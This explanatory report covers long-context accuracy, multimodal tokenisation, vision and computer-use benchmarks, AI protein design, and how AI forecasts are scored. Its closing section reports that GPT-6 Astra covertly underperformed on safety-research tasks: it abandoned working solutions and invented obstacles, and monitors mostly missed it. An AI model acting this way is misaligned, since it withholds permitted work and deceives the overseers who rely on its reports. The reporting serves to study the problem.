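The number of words also affected scores. When the researchers used shorter words, fitting 60,000 into the same 128,000 input tokens, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. In this comparison, it could use up to 128,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer. With the usual limit of 16,000, it scored 62% on the original list. Models failed mainly because they ran out of tokens, so the test measures how efficiently a model searches as well as how well it reads.

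### Why accuracy falls

One explanation is that irrelevant tokens dilute attention. In the earlier sentence about Maria's cat, the model gave "cat" 79% of its attention when working out what "it" meant. If the input also contained 1,000 irrelevant tokens, each with a score of −3, each would get very little attention, but together they would take most of it, and the share for "cat" would drop to 27%. With 100,000 such tokens, it would drop to 0.4%.

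However, the weights depend exponentially on the scores, so the model can make up for this dilution. If training raises the score of "cat" from 3 to about 10, its share goes back to 79% even with 100,000 irrelevant tokens. Dilution makes long inputs harder to use, but it doesn't set a fixed limit. None of the three 2026 studies measured attention weights, so the evidence on dilution is indirect.

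There is better evidence that distracting material makes models less accurate. A longer document usually contains more passages that resemble the answer. If a model mistakes each one for the answer 1% of the time, it will be right about 90% of the time when there are 10 and only 37% of the time when there are 100. Jain and Velingker's results support this explanation, since moving the same misleading passages around changed Opus 4.6's score from 1% to 98%. But the models Chroma tested also got worse when the extra text was unrelated to the question, so distraction probably isn't the whole explanation.

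Models may also do badly on long inputs because they trained mostly on shorter ones. According to Huang and colleagues, most of the models they tested were within or near their training window only up to 128,000 tokens. Some models' scores dropped sharply just beyond that length. Claude Opus 4.5's overall score, for example, fell from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000. This is weak evidence for the training explanation, because some of these models also had windows too small for the longer inputs.

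Later rounds of training can also make models worse at using long inputs. Yen and colleagues found that several models did worse on LEAPS than their versions trained only to predict text, and the models trained to reason at length lost the most. They suspect that training aimed at reasoning can weaken other long-input skills. On ATLAS, however, models that reasoned before answering generally lost less as the input grew. The results may differ because Yen and colleagues allowed about 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning, while Huang and colleagues used each company's recommended settings. But doubling the allowance to 32,000 did not help on LEAPS, so too few tokens can't be the only problem.

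The rise in eight-needle scores between Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, released a year later, is the best evidence that training matters. The longest context windows hardly grew in that time. If the weakness were built into attention, better training should not have removed it, though changes to the models' design may also have helped. Tracking thousands of changes may be harder to fix through training, because a model that misses a single swap can get the final position wrong.

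## How models take in images, video, sound and other data

A language model calculates with lists of numbers, and attention works the same way whether a list stands for a word or part of a photograph. To take in a picture, sound or video, the model must first convert it into such lists. This conversion determines how much detail the model has to work with and how much of the context window the input uses.

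### From a photograph to tokens

Suppose someone sends a photograph of the broken boiler's front panel and asks what is wrong. The software first resizes the picture, say to 896 by 896 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. It then cuts the picture into square patches 14 pixels wide. This gives 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in total, and each patch has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers.

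The model multiplies these 588 numbers by a grid of weights to get a new list describing the patch, then adds a signal for the patch's position. Layers of attention compare the patches with each other, so the list for a patch with a thin red line can reflect that the line is a needle on a dial. To save space, the model merges each block of 16 neighbouring patches, which leaves 256 lists. A final grid of weights converts these lists to the length the language model uses for text tokens, and they join the sequence next to the question. As the model generates its answer, it can give weight to the part of the picture that shows the gauge, just as "it" gave weight to "cat".

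A phone photograph may have 12 million pixels. Google's *Media resolution*, a guide for developers, gives 1,120 tokens as the default for one image in Gemini 3 and 4, so each token covers about 10,700 pixels, a square roughly 100 pixels wide. At the lowest setting, 280 tokens, the square is about 200 pixels wide, and the model can easily miss a difference of a few pixels between two marks on a gauge.

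Developers can add vision to a finished language model by connecting it to a vision model that has learned to match photographs with captions. They train only the small connection and leave both models' weights unchanged. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) and Salesforce's BLIP-2 (2023) worked roughly like this. The method takes little compute, but the vision model tends to capture only what captions mention. "A boiler with a pressure gauge" is a good caption whether the needle points to 1 bar or 2, so training on captions does little to make the vision model record the needle's position.

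A developer can also train one model on text, pictures and sound from the start, as Google says it did with Gemini. If a photograph of a boiler gauge comes before a passage about a fault, reading the gauge more accurately helps the model predict the passage, so training also improves the weights that process pictures. This method costs more, and the developer can't reuse an existing language model. Many developers do something in between, starting with a separate vision part and then training all the weights together. Companies publish too little about their newest models for outsiders to tell how much the choice matters.

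### Sound and video

To turn sound into tokens, software typically cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the strength of each range of pitch in every slice. This produces a kind of picture, with time along one side and pitch along the other, which the model processes much like a photograph. Gemini 3 and 4 use 25 tokens a second for audio, or 90,000 an hour. A transcript of someone speaking at 150 words a minute would need only about 12,000 tokens an hour, but it would omit tone of voice, music and background noise.

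Gemini models normally sample video at one frame a second. Google's video guide gives 258 tokens a frame unless the developer chooses low resolution, so an hour of video takes 3,600 × 258 = 928,800 tokens, not counting sound. *Media resolution* gives newer, slightly different figures.

| Figures | Tokens per frame | One hour of frames | With sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video guide, low resolution | 66 | 237,600 | 352,800 |
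| Video guide, other settings | 258 | 928,800 | 1,044,000 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | 70 | 252,000 | 342,000 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, high resolution | 280 | 1,008,000 | 1,098,000 |

On either set of figures, a million-token window holds about three hours of blurry video or one hour of sharp video.

Sampling video at one frame a second also misses brief events and fast repeated motion. A warning light that flashes once for a tenth of a second has a one in ten chance of being captured. Someone skipping rope exactly twice a second is at the same height in every frame, so the frames show no up-and-down movement.

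*Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes Google's method of letting the model choose which parts of a video to process. The model can load a transcript, the sound or selected frames, and can sample a short stretch at a higher rate. For a 90-minute lecture, it might search the transcript for a term and then load two minutes of slides. The company reports up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy. The trade publication PPC Land points out that these figures come from different tests, and that the test with the largest saving had the smallest gain in accuracy. With this method, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored roughly 90% on 1H-VideoQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about videos of around an hour, where guessing would get 20%. The model looks more closely only where something prompts it to, so it would probably miss a warning light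 that nobody mentions and that falls between the frames of the first pass.

### Charts and documents

Models now read ordinary documents well. Google advises developers that accuracy on PDFs usually stops improving at 560 tokens a page. Models have also improved quickly at reading harder notation. On a test of converting printed string quartets into a machine-readable format, where 1 is a perfect transcription, OpenAI reports 0.84 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

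Charts are harder because the answer is often a length or position rather than a printed number. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% without tools on Chartography, a chart-reading benchmark, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 72.5% and GPT-6 Astra 71.0%. The comparison has no human score, so readers can't use it to judge how far the models are from an attentive person's performance.

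### Operating a computer from screenshots

An agent that uses a computer the way a person does gets a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click, and gets a new screenshot after each action. For computer use, Google recommends its most detailed image setting, which uses 2,240 tokens per image. A 300-step task would produce 672,000 tokens of screenshots if the agent kept them all.

The first *OSWorld* benchmark, from 2024, had 369 tasks in ordinary programs. People completed about 72% of them and the best model about 12%. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 108 much longer workflows across professional programs and 31 websites that the researchers host. Epoch AI puts the median time for a skilled person at about 1.6 hours. Each task has many weighted checkpoints, so researchers can give an agent partial credit or count only tasks where it passes every checkpoint. The best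 system in the paper completed 20.6% of the tasks in full, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026).

Companies usually report partial-credit scores. On the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that work offline, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes a task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. On the revised OSWorld 2.1, Anthropic reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for Astra. Astra scores about seven points higher on 2.1 than on 2.0, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

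Partial credit can make an agent look more dependable than it is. If a task had ten equal checkpoints and an agent had an independent 89.3% chance of passing each, it would finish the whole task only 32% of the time. Failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, which would make the true completion rate higher, but someone who needs a finished expense report will care about that rate rather than the 89.3%.

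Agents that operate computers now fail mainly for reasons other than misreading the screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which asks a model to find the right spot to click in a detailed professional screenshot, Astra scored 92.7% and Sol 76.9%. An agent that missed 7% of its clicks without noticing would almost never finish a 300-step task, so agents must be using the next screenshot to correct many of their mistakes. The agents in *OSWorld2.0* rarely had trouble with basic control of the screen. Instead, they forgot constraints, overlooked information that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks.

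### What people see and models miss

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,876 picture questions that people find easy. Three people working independently had to answer each question correctly. The researchers dropped any question that a model could answer from the text alone, then removed those that models already solved reliably. The scores therefore measure performance on questions selected to be hard for models, not how often models misread pictures in daily life.

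A model gets credit for a question if at least one of three tries is right. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65.6%. Its success rate on a single try must be between 30% and 65.6%. It would be 30% if the model were equally likely to get every question right, and 65.6% if it got each question right either every time or never. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
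|---|---|---|
| Following a line through crossings | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Telling near-identical things apart | 46.4% | 83.4% |
| Recognising mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Reading charts | 55.8% | 78.7% |
| Judging orientation from another viewpoint | 23.1% | 56.5% |
| Reading text exactly as written | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |

Astra can now usually follow lines and tell similar pictures apart, which were standard examples of what models couldn't do. It also got better at counting, but no model that Su and colleagues tested scored above 27.5% on counting. Shown a picture with 106 rings of the same colour, Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, and other models' answers ranged from 16 to 171.

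The other mistakes often come from what a model expects to see. In one picture, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto", which four leading models read as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on every try. In another, a fox faces the viewer but looks to the left, and all four models answered that it was looking at the viewer.

Poor vision doesn't seem to be the main reason models miscount. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) used crops of single shapes from a scene and found that most of Claude Opus 4.7's counting errors did not come from missing or misreading individual shapes. The model may have trouble keeping track of which shapes it has already counted. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, supports this, reporting that models often match specialised counting software when told to locate every item first. But this only helps if the models actually locate the items.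 In the ring picture, models wrote out coordinates for the rings and still reached the wrong total.

Counting is harder still when some of the objects are hidden. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) shows layers of stacked objects, like boxes on a pallet, and gives five possible answers. Every model tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 19.5% and 20.7%, about the same as guessing, while people scored 86.2%. Those two models are several releases old. In a third test, *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), the strongest model got 57% of counting questions right, but there were only 21 of them, so the true figure could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

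Reading an instrument combines several of these skills. Suppose a dial has long marks at 40 and 50 with four short ones between them, and the needle is on the third short mark. Each short mark is worth 2, so the reading is 46, but a model that assumes each is worth 1 will answer 43. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested models on videos of three kinds of gauge with changing readings. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models were not good enough at following the needle or interpreting the scale for safety-critical monitoring. GPT-6 Astra's better scores on charts and lines suggest that newer models would do better, but a person should still check safety-critical gauges.

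### New senses, or old ones with tools

The 2023 forecast that imagined 1.8 million copies of a 2030 model also predicted that the model would take in data that people have no intuition for, such as molecular structures, network traffic, machine code, astronomical images and brain scans. It reasoned that companies would pay for a model that can discuss and edit a protein in plain language, and that the expected shortage of text would push developers towards other large stores of data. A model trained this way might form concepts that people lack.

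Proteins are the best test so far. A protein is a chain of chemical units called amino acids. Their order determines the shape the chain folds into, which largely determines what the protein does. Designers therefore choose a shape that would do the job, find sequences that should fold into it, and make the most promising ones in a laboratory.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 generated protein shapes without specialised biology software. It received the structures of five target proteins, with the place where a small new protein should attach, and wrote code that generated the shapes. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then supplied the sequences, and others helped choose which candidates to make. The research company Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 attached to their targets. Successes per target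 ranged from 1 to 18, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). In other experiments, GPT-6.2 also wrote sequences itself.

| Experiment | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New shapes for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New sequences for existing small binding proteins | 296 | 123 (42%) |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
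| Redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The success rate was much higher when GPT-6.2 started from a protein that already worked. The 11% success rate is the best evidence of new design, but it is hard to credit to GPT-6.2 alone, because the specialised models wrote the sequences and filtered out weak candidates. A clearer test would put shapes from another program through the same sequence-writing and filtering steps. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported higher rates, though rates depend on how strictly a team filters its designs. Binding is only a first step, since a protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does.

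Some scientists suspect that GPT-6.2 was partly repeating its training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, a summary of reporting by *Nature*. OpenAI points to three unpublished structures, for which 14 of 107 designs bound, and to successful sequences that shared only 30–50% of their amino acids with the originals. This makes plain copying unlikely, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed what biological data it trained on, so outsiders can't tell whether the model reasoned from general chemistry or had been trained extensively on proteins.

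The forecast was that the ability would come from a new kind of input, but GPT-6.2 used text and code, the oldest kinds. General models are still far behind specialised ones at predicting a protein's whole shape from its sequence, where perceiving molecules directly should matter most. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* reports that OpenAI's newest internal model averaged 0.38 on this task, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the specialised ESMFold2 scored 0.93. However, GPT-6.2 correctly predicted how a small molecule fits into a protein about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialised DiffDock-L.

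Developers have also tried training on the new data directly. OpenAI built GPT-4b micro, a small model trained on proteins, and found that performance improved predictably with model size and data, much as it does for language models. OpenAI warned that computer tests of protein models are often weak evidence of how useful the models are in the real world. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) presents a model that turns a plain-language description into a protein structure and beat its rivals on 15 of 18 structural properties. It comes close to the forecast's idea of discussing proteins in plain language, but it does only this one task.

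General models have so far gained more from tools than from training on molecular data. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview to run protein-design campaigns of 24 to 48 hours against 16 targets. The agents chose where the proteins would attach, installed open-source design programs and ranked 30 designs for each target, and no person made any design decision. An agent that can run ESMFold2 gets that program's score of 0.93 without having learned to fold proteins. Such programs were trained on molecular data, so the data still matters, but the general model doesn't have to be trained on it.

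Machine code seems to be following the same pattern. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%. People normally do this work with a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions, and an agent can use one too. In either field, evidence of a new sense would be an ability that remains without tools and that training on ordinary text can't explain.

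### Open forecasts

The 2023 forecast that models would gain new senses by 2030 has no resolution criteria. If a leading model only has to work usefully with molecular structures, the forecast is close to coming true. If the model must be trained on raw molecular data and learn concepts that people lack, there is little evidence for it yet. The same forecast gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-model Ferrari on its own. In Anthropic's latest robotics tests, which were run in a simulator, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%. These scores show fast progress, but the tests leave out most of the difficulty of handling small plastic parts.

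Researchers disagree about whether general models will overtake specialised ones in biology. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialised models to keep an edge on most individual tasks, Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*. Others told *Nature* that general models could eventually surpass systems such as AlphaFold. Neither side gave a date. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) gives average scores for predicting whole structures of 0.16 for GPT-5.6, 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for the internal model, an average gain of about 0.11 from one model to the next. A general model would need five more gains of that size to match ESMFold2, if the gains don't shrink and no successor to ESMFold2 scores higher.

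## How the forecasts are scored and how they have fared

A testable forecast needs a date, a measure, resolution criteria and a probability. Some researchers expect general AI models to overtake specialised ones in biology eventually, but nobody can ever show that this forecast is wrong, because it has no date. "AI will be brilliant at mathematics" lacks all four elements. A better forecast is "There is a 30% chance that an AI will reach the gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad, within the contest's time limits", which has nearly all of them but doesn't specify who marks the proofs.

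### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score:

(p − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

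Under this formula, forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance. If that is right, answering 30% gives an average score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Answering 0% to sound decisive gives a worse average score of 0.3.

A simple count of hits and misses is much less useful. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. Whether that is a good record depends on how likely the forecasts were to come true.

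### The olympiad forecasts of Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how AI would develop, looked for a question that would soon test their views. They chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives the exact wording. Yudkowsky's probability was "at least 16%", and he later stood by more than 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano wrote "Maybe I'll go 8%" for gold by an AI built before one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky didn't raise his number afterwards, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

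AI reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. Christiano's Brier score is (0.08 − 1)², or about 0.85, and Yudkowsky's is (0.16 − 1)², or about 0.71. Lower is better, so Yudkowsky did better, but both did far worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have scored 0.006 and Yudkowsky 0.026.

Christiano had proposed comparing the two probabilities directly. Yudkowsky gave the event a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%, which earns him one bit of credit. If AI had failed, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% chance he gave to failure was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano also warned that the question mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

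The two men had forecast slightly different events, since Yudkowsky's wording allowed an attempt at any time before the end of 2025. Christiano later set out his conditions for conceding in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold. Only complete solutions would count, and the system would have 4.5 hours for each day's problems. Its builders had to fix the software and settings before the contest, and could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's marking of its own proofs if it looked defensible. OpenAI chose its own graders, so this last rule could have mattered, but the olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs. The Manifold question resolved to yes on 9 December 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result.

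Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth. Both gold-level systems failed the sixth problem in 2025, so that forecast seems to have held up. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* points out that the five problems the systems solved were all much easier than the hardest one AlphaProof had solved a year earlier. A medal depends partly on which problems the organisers choose, so one gold is a noisy measure of progress.

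### Forecasts for 2030, checked four years early

Most of the predictions in Steinhardt's 2023 forecast, including the Metaculus medians he used, are not due yet, but events have already overtaken several.

| Forecast | Expected by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on APPS, a set of programming problems (Metaculus median) | 2027 | Developers now report harder tests, and models have saturated SWE-bench |
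| Gold medal at the olympiad (Metaculus median) | 2028 | Happened in July 2025 |
| Better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems | 2030 | Very probably true already |
| Works for several human-equivalent days before people must reset or steer it | 2030 | True of some tasks, but not reliably |
| Trained on new kinds of data, such as molecular structures, and may form concepts people lack | 2030 | Little evidence so far |
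| Runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up, while people direct and evaluate | 2030 | A fair description of 2026 |

Steinhardt made the theorem forecast precise by describing a contest in which the model and the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego would try to prove five theorems picked at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. He gave a 50% chance that the 2030 model would prove more of them than the median professor, and do it faster. Nobody seems to have run this contest, but a model that produces publishable results on hundreds of open problems would probably win it.

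The forecast about working for several days is harder to judge. Agents have kept improving a training program for more than a week, but they still fail most of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks. Steinhardt's forecast in the last row may still prove wrong if people have stopped directing the research by 2030.

In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that AI would help formalise proof sketches by 2030. This was too cautious, since agents did much more than that within a year. Epoch AI also forecast that AI would write complex scientific software from a plain description. This has not been tested directly yet, because benchmarks such as FrontierCode 2.0 test changes to existing projects.

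Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI were bolder in a 2025 podcast about the next 15 years of AI. Epoch AI's transcript doesn't label the speakers, but one of them would "not be that surprised" if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. One speaker thought the most likely outcome was that by 2030 AI would have done most of the work on one famous problem, with a mathematician pointing it in the right direction. This describes the Riemann proof of November 2026 well. But "not that surprised" could mean 10% or 40%, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for that forecast.

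Other forecasters expected a much longer wait. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035, and that Terence Tao suggested in October 2026 that people and AI might prove it by 2050. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. It requires a proof in a peer-reviewed journal and an AI "operating independently". Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann proof, so it may never count.

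### Tournaments and expert panels

Tournaments are better evidence than individual examples, which are easy to pick to suit an argument, because the organisers fix the questions in advance. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on four AI questions.

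| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions. All four depended on how fast language models would improve, so someone who was wrong about that in 2022 would probably miss all of them. The table therefore shows something closer to one large error than to four independent ones.

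Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. People who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about human extinction than those who did badly.

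The institute also runs LEAP, a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In August and September 2025 the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem a year after the panel made these forecasts.

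On that reading, the 10% forecast scores 0.81. But some panelists gave low numbers because of the two-year wait in the prize rules. If the question requires the prize itself, the answer for 2027 will be no, and the same forecast will score 0.01. Panelists who gave high numbers often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems. A different company solved one first, slightly later than he had predicted for his own.

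In another survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the length of the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time on METR's test by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median predictions of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median prediction for the end of the year and close to the other two.

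### A survey that mostly got the benchmarks right

Forecasters have sometimes done much better. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey that asked them to predict AI progress by the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers and expected very powerful AI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

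| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
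| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was because some people answered after OpenAI announced, in December 2024, that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who answered before the announcement. Later respondents gave much higher forecasts.

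SWE-bench Verified is the one benchmark where the median forecast was too high. Epoch found this puzzling because it estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. OpenAI's later audit implied that models could legitimately score at most about 84%, so the forecast of 88% was above that limit, and part of the shortfall came from flaws in the benchmark.

In the survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so its results give no reason to trust one group's long-range forecasts over the other's.

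### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has graded the many dated numbers in its own scenario, AI 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, at which a change that the scenario fits into a year takes about 18 months. By July 2026, with more data, they put the pace nearer 75%, which shortens the 18 months to 16. They judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

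The AI Futures Project was furthest off on how much AI speeds up programmers. Its scenario came out before METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced developers were slower with AI. In a reply to readers, the group said its starting estimate had been too high, and that the speed-up in late 2025 was probably about what it had assumed for early 2025. A comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the scenario's authors, says AI companies' revenue was higher than the scenario forecast.

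The group then made the opposite mistake. It moved its dates later in December 2025, then earlier in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change to coding agents improving faster than the group had expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than the AI moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

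Forecasts of how much AI speeds up AI research also seem to have been too low. Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR later estimated a speed-up of about 2 times at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI, but did not rule out 1.3, so the top of Greenblatt's range could still be right.

### Which way the errors run

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI abilities would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but also underestimated it, as Todd says he did. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Readers who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done quite well.

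The forecasts that proved too fast were mostly about how AI would affect people's work and opinions. The developers in METR's first trial wrongly expected AI to save them time, AI 2027 overestimated the speed-up in programming, and respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated public concern. The main exception is revenue, where even enthusiasts expected only about half the actual figure.

The pattern probably arises partly because developers can train directly on tasks that a program marks, so benchmark scores can jump within months. Changing how a firm's staff work requires reorganising reviews and responsibilities, however well the model is trained. Forecasters can also overestimate technological progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

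Forecasters could correct for the pattern by predicting faster progress in every AI forecast, but this would be risky. The errors come from a few years when reasoning models and heavy spending sped up progress. If growth in spending slows, the same correction would make forecasts overestimate progress.

### How a test can mislead

A forecast can also get the wrong score because the test is faulty. When a benchmark saturates, progress seems to stop, and forecasters who ignore the maximum score can predict impossible results. The highest possible average on RE-Bench was about 1.82, but some respondents to the 2025 survey predicted higher averages.

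Errors in a benchmark's stored answers also distort scores. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI built it, and corrected 42% of the problems in 2026. Not every correction changes a score, but if a fifth of the stored answers were wrong, a model that solved 60% of the problems would score only about 48%. The 40.7% score that seemed to confirm the 2025 forecast predates the corrections, so the match may be less close than it appeared. OpenAI, which commissioned the benchmark, also has the problems and solutions except for a reserved set of 50. That is a reason for caution about its own models' scores, even if it never trained on the problems.

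Sometimes the developer judges whether a forecast about its own work came true, as OpenAI did with its automated research intern. The 2025 survey had the same problem when it asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised three of them, for which the median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30%. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, during the year, so that question could not be resolved.

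A weak set-up can make a model look less able than it is, as happened to GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Too little testing can also understate what models can do. The final RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. A forecast of the best score by December therefore depends partly on how much effort testers are expected to make.

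A model may perform below its ability on a test without disclosing it. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI found this in GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. The lower score was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning, for example about teaching other models to evade monitoring, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

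Cheating makes scores too high, covert underperformance makes them too low, and both can affect the same test. OpenAI could measure the gap only because Astra worked harder under one of the two descriptions. The comparison would not detect a model that held back equally under both. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap, so comparing the two models on safety research alone would have understated Astra's improvement.
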